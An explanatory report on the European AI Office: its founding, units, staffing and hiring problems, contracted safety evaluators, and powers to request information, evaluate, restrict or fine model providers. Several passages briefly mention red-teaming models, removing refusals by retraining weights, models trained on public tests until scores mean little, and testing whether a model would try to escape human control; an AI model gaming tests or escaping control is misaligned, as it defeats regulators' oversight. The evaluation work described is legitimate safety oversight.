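# The European AI Office: Founding, Structure, Staffing and Powers

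## How the AI Office was founded and how it is organised

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It opened in 2024 as a directorate of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use the Office to investigate and fine those developers. The Office also runs much of the EU's effort to get European firms, hospitals and public bodies to build and use AI, and four of its six units work mainly on that.

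### The law behind the Office

The rules come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and the duties grow with the risk of the use. A few uses are illegal. Since 2 December 2026, these include making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council have postponed those requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products. They did so in the AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026.

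A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained network underneath a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses a GPT model to produce its answers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The article defines the provider as the person, company, public authority or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A company based outside the EU, such as in San Francisco or Hangzhou, is therefore a provider once it places its model on the EU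 market.

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. In a 2025 question-and-answer page, the European Commission described this as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, sets out the legal test. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, roughly those of the best existing models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion elementary calculations), a threshold the omnibus did not change.

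The computation threshold is a proxy for capability. Anyone with the training records can estimate computation, whereas measuring what a model can do takes experts and time. But developers keep getting the same capability from less computation, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Until it does, a powerful model trained below the threshold can be classified as having systemic risk only through an evaluation or a Commission decision. The Office needs people who can test models for both routes.

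### From decision to working office

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Parliament and Council reached political agreement on it on 8 December 2023. Before they adopted the text, the Commission set up the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, signed on its behalf. The decision entered into force on 21 February "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could begin early. The Commission reserved the option of revising it once the Act was law, but the decision is still in force.

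On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the Office's internal structure. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported the next day that the Commission was restructuring an existing DG CNECT directorate, and that Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, would head it. The Office was therefore not entirely new, although the Daily Sabah (2024), carrying a report by the news agency AFP, described it as a new office of technology experts, lawyers and economists. The new structure took effect on 16 June. The AI Act, which the Office was to enforce, entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over five months after the Office was established.

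### Tasks, staff and money in the 2024 decision

The Office's tasks fall into three groups. The group closest to supervision concerns general-purpose models. The European Commission asked the Office to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what these models can do, especially very large ones. It also asked the Office to monitor whether providers apply the rules, watch for unforeseen risks, and investigate possible infringements, including by collecting complaints and running evaluations.

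The Office also has a longer list of preparatory and supporting tasks for the Act as a whole. It helps to prepare guidelines, standardisation requests and secondary legislation. It encourages the drafting of codes of practice and monitors how they work. It supports regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can test AI products under an authority's supervision. It also acts as secretariat to the advisory bodies. Most of the verbs in the list are modest ones, such as assist, contribute, facilitate and prepare. Even in an infringement case, the Office's task is "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission".

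The remaining tasks have little to do with enforcement. The Office is to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems", help European competitiveness and growth, work with start-ups, follow AI markets, and represent the EU's approach abroad. The Office has had this promotional mandate from the start, set out in the same article as its mandate to enforce the Act.

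The Commission gave the Office no new money in the decision. Permanent officials were to come from DG CNECT staff who already worked on AI or whom the department could move from other work. To pay staff on other contracts, the Commission shifted funds within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology. It charged the running costs to the programme's AI budget, so the Office was to supervise AI companies with money meant to spread the use of AI. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council have since added a sentence to the Act under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" for enforcement. The sentence specifies no sum, and the funding is subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

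### Legal status and chain of command

The AI Office has less autonomy than its name suggests. Under the 2024 decision, it belongs to the administrative structure of DG CNECT, a department of the European Commission, and works under that department's annual management plan. The EU's decentralised agencies, such as its cybersecurity agency ENISA, have their own legal personality, budget and management board. The AI Office has none of these. In a footnote, the Commission also ruled out the intermediate status of a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, which the anti-fraud office OLAF has. Like a division of a national ministry, the AI Office cannot sign a contract or go to court in its own name.

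The Act likewise defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and provides that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission" (definition reproduced alongside *Article 64* on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the Office.

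Under this definition, references to "the AI Office" in the 2026 amendments mean the Commission. The wording can mislead, because in the omnibus the European Parliament and Council repeatedly wrote that "the AI Office" may open an investigation, adopt a decision or impose periodic penalty payments, as if it were a separate authority. The title of the July 2026 procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), refers explicitly to proceedings "by the Commission". The Commission therefore decides whether to fine a model provider, and a provider that wants to contest a fine sues the Commission before the EU courts in Luxembourg.

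If staff in one of the AI Office's units conclude that a provider has broken the rules, the case moves up through the Commission, starting with their head of unit, who reports to the Office's director, Sioli. Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* lists the Office as Directorate A of DG CNECT in the 2026 hierarchy, with Sioli answering to the director-general, Roberto Viola, who works under the commissioner for digital and frontier technologies, Henna Virkkunen. Other departments, including the Commission's lawyers, normally comment on a draft before the commissioner takes it to the college. The college consists of the 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who decide by majority and are collectively responsible for the result. It can authorise a commissioner or a senior official to sign routine measures in its name, so not every letter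 to a company goes through all these steps. A contested fine would go to the full college, so the AI Office would propose it and the commissioners, who are politicians, would make the decision.

### The units

The newest list of the AI Office's units, on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page as of May 2026, has six units and two advisers. Five of the units date from the 2024 structure.

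Two of the Office's six units regulate. The Regulation and Compliance unit is responsible for the uniform application of the Act across the member states, works with national authorities, and takes part in investigations and sanctions. The AI Safety unit identifies the systemic risks of the most capable models, works out how to test for them, and examines how providers could reduce them. A case against the provider of such a model would need legal work from the first unit and technical judgement from the second. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Safety unit had more than a quarter of the Office's staff in 2026.

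The other four units mostly promote AI:

- **Excellence in AI and Robotics** supports and funds research and development. It coordinates GenAI4EU, an initiative to bring generative AI into 14 industrial sectors and the public sector.
- **AI Innovation and Policy Coordination** oversees the EU's AI strategy and follows trends and investment. It encourages firms to take up AI through advice centres (European Digital Innovation Hubs) and through AI Factories, where developers get access to public supercomputers. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, so its work touches on regulation more than that of the other three.
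- **AI for Societal Good** handles projects with international partners in fields such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- **AI in Health and Life Science** is the later addition. It gives a unit of its own to a sector that the Commission had singled out in its AI Continent action plan of April 2025, a programme for AI growth in areas such as healthcare and cars.

The advisers do not belong to any of the units. The Lead Scientific Adviser is responsible for the scientific quality of the Office's work, above all in testing and evaluating models, so the role is closest to the work of the AI Safety unit. The International Affairs Adviser handles cooperation with partners abroad, including similar institutions.

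The number of units is a poor guide to how the Office divides its effort, since units can be large or small and the same director runs all of them. It does show that promotion is more than a minor part of the Office's work. DG CNECT also combines promotion with regulation, as its page on the European Commission's site, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, states: "We support, fund and regulate digital and frontier technologies". Critics dispute whether one body should do both, but the Commission already combined them before the Office existed.

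### The bodies around the Office

Several bodies advise the Office or share its work, but none can give it orders. One is the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The EU's data protection supervisor attends as an observer and the AI Office attends without a vote, under the Act's governance rules as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*. The Board coordinates national authorities and advises on how to apply the Act. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code of practice is adequate.

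The Scientific Panel has sixty independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. They advise the Office on general-purpose models and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose systemic risk. Such an alert is one way a model below the computing threshold can come under the stricter rules. Member states can also call on the experts for a fee.

The Advisory Forum provides a wider range of views. Its members come from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, universities, think tanks and civil society. A few public and standard-setting bodies, including ENISA and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, have permanent seats.

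The AI Office also gets technical help from within the Commission. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a research centre in the Commission's in-house science service, which set it up to study the algorithms of large online platforms. In the 2024 decision, the Commission named ECAT as a partner for evaluating and testing general-purpose models.

National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which approves and oversees the bodies that certify AI products, and at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale. The market surveillance authority must be independent, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

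National authorities used to be responsible mainly for AI systems, and the Office mainly for general-purpose models. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council expanded the Office's role. It now has exclusive competence over AI systems that a provider, or another company in the same group, builds on the provider's own general-purpose model, and over AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for systems in the first group that are used in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, finance and the courts.

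In practice, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's own model, while the Dutch authorities supervise a recruitment tool that a Dutch start-up builds on the same model. If a national authority suspects an infringement involving a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

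## Who leads and staffs the Office, and whether that is enough

### The director and her heads of unit

Lucilla Sioli, who has directed the AI Office since it opened, is an economist and a career official. According to *Lucilla Sioli*, a short biography from IHI, an EU partnership with the health industry, she holds doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan and has worked for the Commission since 1997. Besides her work on the AI Act, she coordinates the EU's AI strategy and research, international cooperation, and projects in healthcare, robotics and advanced manufacturing. She can spend only part of her time supervising model providers, so that work depends heavily on the people directly below her.

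Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that four of the five units had a head when the new structure took effect in June 2024. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CNECT, took over regulation and compliance. The other three heads were Cécile Huet (AI and robotics), Martin Bailey (AI for societal good) and Małgorzata Nikowska (innovation and policy coordination). The Commission still had to find a head of AI Safety and a Lead Scientific Adviser, the two posts most closely tied to testing models. An internal source expected no announcement before the summer.

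### Two long vacancies

The AI Safety unit then went eighteen months without a head. On 19 December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the job had gone to Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. The article also reported that a recent departure would bring further changes in the Office's leadership. By then the legal duties of model providers had applied for more than four months, and the Commission had finished the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply.

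The unit still recruited some strong candidates during the vacancy. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* named three of the unit's specialists: Jan Brauner, its first member, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND; Simon Möller, from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute that year.

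The search for a Lead Scientific Adviser took longer still. The Commission looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written a little over 100 days after the Office was set up, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued that this was a mistake. They thought the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a highly qualified AI scientist. They added that the adviser would influence later hiring, and that the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. They noted that the UK institute had taken less than three months to recruit people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. Its American counterpart had appointed Paul Christiano,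 a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety about as quickly.

The Commission advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that it was still empty in May 2025. The Commission wanted a European if possible, having faced a backlash in 2023 when it chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as its chief economist for competition cases. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was among the critics, and she withdrew.

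Alessandro Abate, professor of verification and control at Oxford, became the Office's Lead Scientific Advisor in summer 2026. University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, meaning systems that behave partly at random. Verification here means showing mathematically that such a system will stay within set limits, or how likely it is to. Abate came from outside the EU institutions, which answers the think tank's main objection. However, he is an academic, while Petropoulos and Reddel had held up a veteran of a leading AI company as the model. He also arrived about two years after the Office opened, just as its enforcement powers began.

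### How many people work there

Published staff numbers range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups. The lowest comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. The Commission had opened a recruitment call that summer (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, European Commission, 2026). Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times gave another count in an article of 27 September, which is summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

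| Date | Number | Whom it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 100 | Whole Office, with 140 planned by the end of the year | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office, including more than 40 in AI Safety | Agence Europe |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
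| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Additional people to monitor AI companies | McNeil |
| Summer 2026 | About 40 | Contract agents to be hired over 2027, if the budget allows | European Commission |
| September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety unit | Uuk |

The June figures are the most authoritative, because Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave them in a written reply to a member of the European Parliament. Stan's 36 almost certainly refers to the AI Safety unit too. A few departures, or leaving out assistants, could account for the gap between 36 and "over 40", though neither source explains it. It is less clear what McNeil's 38 refers to, but it is close to the 40 or so posts in the Commission's call. If those are the same jobs, the Commission had not yet hired most of the "new team" in the headlines.

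The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had at least 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. Half a year after that deadline, Virkkunen put the number at just over 140.

### How the Commission hires

The Commission can staff the Office with permanent officials, temporary agents, contract agents, and experts on loan from national administrations. The European Commission (2025) advertised a temporary agent post in the compliance unit at grades from AD5, the entry level for graduates, up to AD12, which is fairly senior. But it has hired technical specialists mainly as contract agents, who start on a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years in total.

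Under the 2026 call, for example, applicants register in a database run by the EU's personnel selection office and fill in a separate form expressing interest in the AI Office. When a post falls vacant, recruiters search the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Neither the test nor the interview commits the Commission to an offer. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and work in Brussels.

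The European Commission seeks technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, mostly for the Regulation and Compliance unit and the AI Safety unit. The technology specialists it wants include people who evaluate and attack models, study their internal workings, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, know the chips that models run on, or forecast AI progress. It also wants experts in loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Commission sets minimum years of experience for legal officers and paralegals but not for technology specialists, which is sensible because some of the best people in the field are young. De Biase (2026), in *L’AI Office si rafforza*, took the list as a sign that the Commission wants to understand the technical problems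 in depth instead of checking models against the wording of the law.

Part of this recruitment is for new work. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for an assistant who might help recruit staff for enforcement under Article 75, which covers the AI systems that the Office supervises. The omnibus enlarged this group of systems. Some of the 40 newcomers will therefore work on chatbots and other products, and the teams that assess the underlying models will grow by fewer than 40 people.

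Hiring is slow. The first call for technology specialists had a deadline of 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. That December, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described recruitment from the March calls as still under way. The March and July 2024 rounds eventually produced 27 technology specialists, by Transformer's count. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and a donor to Transformer's publisher.

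Pay is the other difficulty. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job postings, on which EU staff pay little national tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries were good by the standards of almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can get. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave recruiters almost no room to offer a particular candidate more.

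Nationality narrows the field further. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that few Europeans have the necessary expertise, and that many of those who do have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. EU institutions can employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, as the Commission pointed out in the Scott Morton affair, but the 2026 call makes no such exception. There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule required this and thought it was more of an unspoken political wish. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, contains some written evidence of this pressure in a footnote that refers to a list of under-represented member states.

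### Expertise from outside

The Commission can work around some of these limits by buying expertise. In 2025 it issued a €9,080,000 tender for technical assistance on AI safety, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks, meaning harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth pays for software and computing support to test how models behave as agents that carry out long tasks with tools. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, put the cyber lot at €2 million and the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each.

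For each risk, contractors work out with the Office how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes unacceptable, then build tests for that risk. Under the European Commission's tender description, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the new tests are private to the Commission. This matters because developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or not, until its score means little. The contractors also run complex evaluations on request, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when a model helps them.

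A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners for the next three years: SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will attack models to find weaknesses. The consultancy Technopolis leads the sociotechnical lot with the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit and others. That work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

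FAR.AI and SecureBio are American organisations and GovAI is British, so the tender gives the Office access to people it could hardly have hired under its citizenship rule. But the contracts are modest, at about €3 million a year for three years. If one expert costs €150,000 a year with overheads, that would pay for roughly twenty people across all six lots. The Office also still needs its own specialists to tell contractors what to test, judge whether the results are sound, and defend them when a provider's lawyers and engineers dispute them.

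### Whether the staff match the task

Several critics have proposed staffing levels for the Office. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff, well above the size of the whole Office today. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, judged the Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". In September 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same 160 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That Czech article treats 36 officials as the EU's whole enforcement team, which is too low because the compliance unit also works on infringement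 cases.

The New York Times reporters spoke to more than 20 people. According to Uuk's summary, they found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building its technical expertise. Voss returned to the subject that autumn, saying enforcement of the Act was not at the level he would like.

After news about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied in June 2026 that most of the AI Safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Agence Europe reported. She could also point to help from ENISA, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. The contractors and the sixty members of the Scientific Panel add further expertise.

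The reply fairly answers the concern that the Office is staffed mainly by lawyers, but it gives less evidence about whether the staff know enough about the most capable models. Cybersecurity is only one of the risks the unit has to assess, and a background in it does not by itself equip someone to test whether a model would help build a biological weapon or try to escape human control. If the unit divided its 40 people evenly among the tender's five types of risk, each type would get eight people, including managers and assistants.

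The small number of companies to supervise counts in the Commission's favour. Transformer counted 27 signatories of the Code of Practice in mid-September 2025, and not all of them make models with systemic risk. The unit therefore has more than one person per signatory. But the companies with the most capable models release new ones every few months, on schedules the Office does not control.

The UK's AI Security Institute is the closest comparison for technical work. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. The AI Office's AI Safety unit is described as having more than 40 staff, most of them technical, which suggests about 20 to 40 technical people. The institute therefore probably has two to four times as many technical staff, a smaller lead than the total headcounts suggest. It pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality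 for many technical posts. It also started with £100 million, against €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations cited by Transformer. Those sums may not cover the same period or kinds of spending, so they are only roughly comparable.

The British institute has no AI law to enforce and cannot fine anyone, so it can put most of its effort into research and testing. The AI Office must also build case files, respect the companies' rights of defence and prepare decisions that will stand up in court. The Office has fewer staff than the institute, even though this legal work means it needs more to achieve a comparable level of technical scrutiny.

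For legal work, the better comparison is with the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. They also belong to DG CNECT, so they work under the same pay scales and hierarchy. Christoph writes that the DSA team had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience in EU competition cases, though he gives no headcount. Its funding is also steadier than the AI Office's, because the largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee for their supervision.

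Critics have the stronger case on the Office's size and pay, and the Commission has partly conceded the point by seeking 40 more people for enforcement. The Office's record on technical competence is more mixed. It has hired some well-regarded specialists and contracted others, but it left its two most important technical posts empty for most of its first two years.

The Office may find it as hard to keep staff as to recruit them. The Commission made the 2027 posts conditional on that year's budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Technology specialists who joined as contract agents in 2024 will reach their six-year limit in 2030. Unless they get another kind of post, the Office will have to replace its most experienced model testers while trying to reach the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain wants in place by 2030.

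## What the Office may demand of model providers

### What providers owe, and what the code is worth

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider must document technical information about its model. The Office and national authorities can request this documentation, and the provider must give a version of it to companies that build the model into their own products (downstream providers). The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization, Greece's public copyright body. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

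Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Office, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Parliament and Council wrote both articles in general terms, without specifying which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable.

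The voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Providers that sign it can rely on it to show compliance, while those that don't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duties. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can open a case against a signatory without first having to rebut a legal presumption that it complies. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

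### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change these three dates.

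In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) describes the year in between as an adaptation period that the legislators wrote into the Act. Both sides needed it, because the Commission published the code only in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, and the AI Safety unit had no head until that December.

Christoph explains that during the gap the Office could engage with providers informally but not compel them. A Commission statement of 1 August 2025, reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, announced guidelines on who must comply and a template for the training summary. Under the guidelines, the rules cover models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk.

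A provider risked no fine for ignoring an informal question in March 2026. But if it was breaching Article 53 or 55 at the time and continued past 2 August, the Commission can now pursue that breach. The Commission probably cannot penalise a breach that ended before that date, because EU courts do not normally accept retroactive penalties. The 2027 date has limited effect because the leading companies replace their models every few months. It mostly helps providers whose older models are still running inside other firms' products.

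### How a case can start

Article 89 allows the Office to monitor, without waiting for a complaint, whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the code. The Office also has three channels for outside tips, which differ in who may use them and what they cover.

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, invites complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The complainant must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and why it thinks the provider broke them. These firms rely on the provider's documentation, so they are well placed to notice when it is poor, but they also depend on the provider they would be accusing. They cannot complain anonymously, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint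 routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

Everyone else can use the Complaint Tool, which the Commission announced on 30 July 2026 in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that individuals, companies and public-interest organisations can write in any official EU language. They can complain only about AI systems that the Office supervises. A consumer group worried about a model itself has no formal complaint route, but it could often complain about the provider's chatbot instead.

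The Whistleblower Tool is older than the other two channels. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates it to the end of November 2025 and lists its intended users as employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of providers. They can report anonymously about both models and systems. Legal protection against retaliation applied only from August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so those who used it earlier took a risk. Insiders may still be the Office's best source on matters customers cannot see, such as a company ignoring its own test results.

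The Scientific Panel has a more formal role under Article 90, which lets it send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission then informs the AI Board and may use any of the powers described below. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use those powers when their own work requires it.

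### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, says the Commission may demand the documents a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it gives reasons and needs the information for its own tasks.

Before requesting information, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which might make the request unnecessary or narrower. If the Commission goes ahead, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider must answer, and it remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers write the reply.

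*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a provider can be fined for refusing a request, wherever it has its headquarters. A provider can also be fined for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Both fines can apply even if the provider meets every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

### Evaluations and access to the model

The Office needs more of a reason to test a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation on two grounds. The first is that the provider's answers to an information request were not enough to judge whether it complies. The second, which applies only to models with systemic risk, is to investigate that risk. The Office can begin such an investigation without first requesting information, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which has no veto.

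The Act mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that paying customers use, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission's procedural rules of 20 July 2026, which entered into force on 10 August, specify what this covers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can ask for as much access as the provider gives its own employees, or more. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot offer a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

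The level of access determines what testers can learn. Through an ordinary API, they see the model as a customer does, with the provider's filters in place. With the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and find out what someone who stole it could do. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, which helps keep them private.

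The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It may choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, recruit through an open call or use a procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract does not automatically rule the expert out. A strict ban could have excluded many of the organisations that can test the most capable models, because they have worked for the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot block the appointment.

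If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it. It has no power to take the weights by force.

### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 54 obliges companies outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The Commission may also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also require the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, or to withdraw or recall the model.

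The first of these powers does not cover Article 55. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects its safety testing, but the clearest route to ordering better safeguards requires an evaluation first. The Office's capacity to test models therefore matters more than a quick reading of its powers would suggest. The withdrawal clause does not require an evaluation, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would need strong evidence to defend a withdrawal in court.

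A structured dialogue can come before an order here too. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen it.

In its July rules, the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures against a provider before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Articles 88 to 94 contain no express power of this kind, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission exceeded what the Act lets it regulate through implementing rules.

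If a provider defies an order, the sanction is again a fine. The Commission cannot switch a model off, and no order can bring back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Rights of defence and fines

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance rules for products. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Unless the matter is urgent, it must also give the provider at least ten working days to respond before taking the measure.

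When the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the provider preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, because it may contain other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

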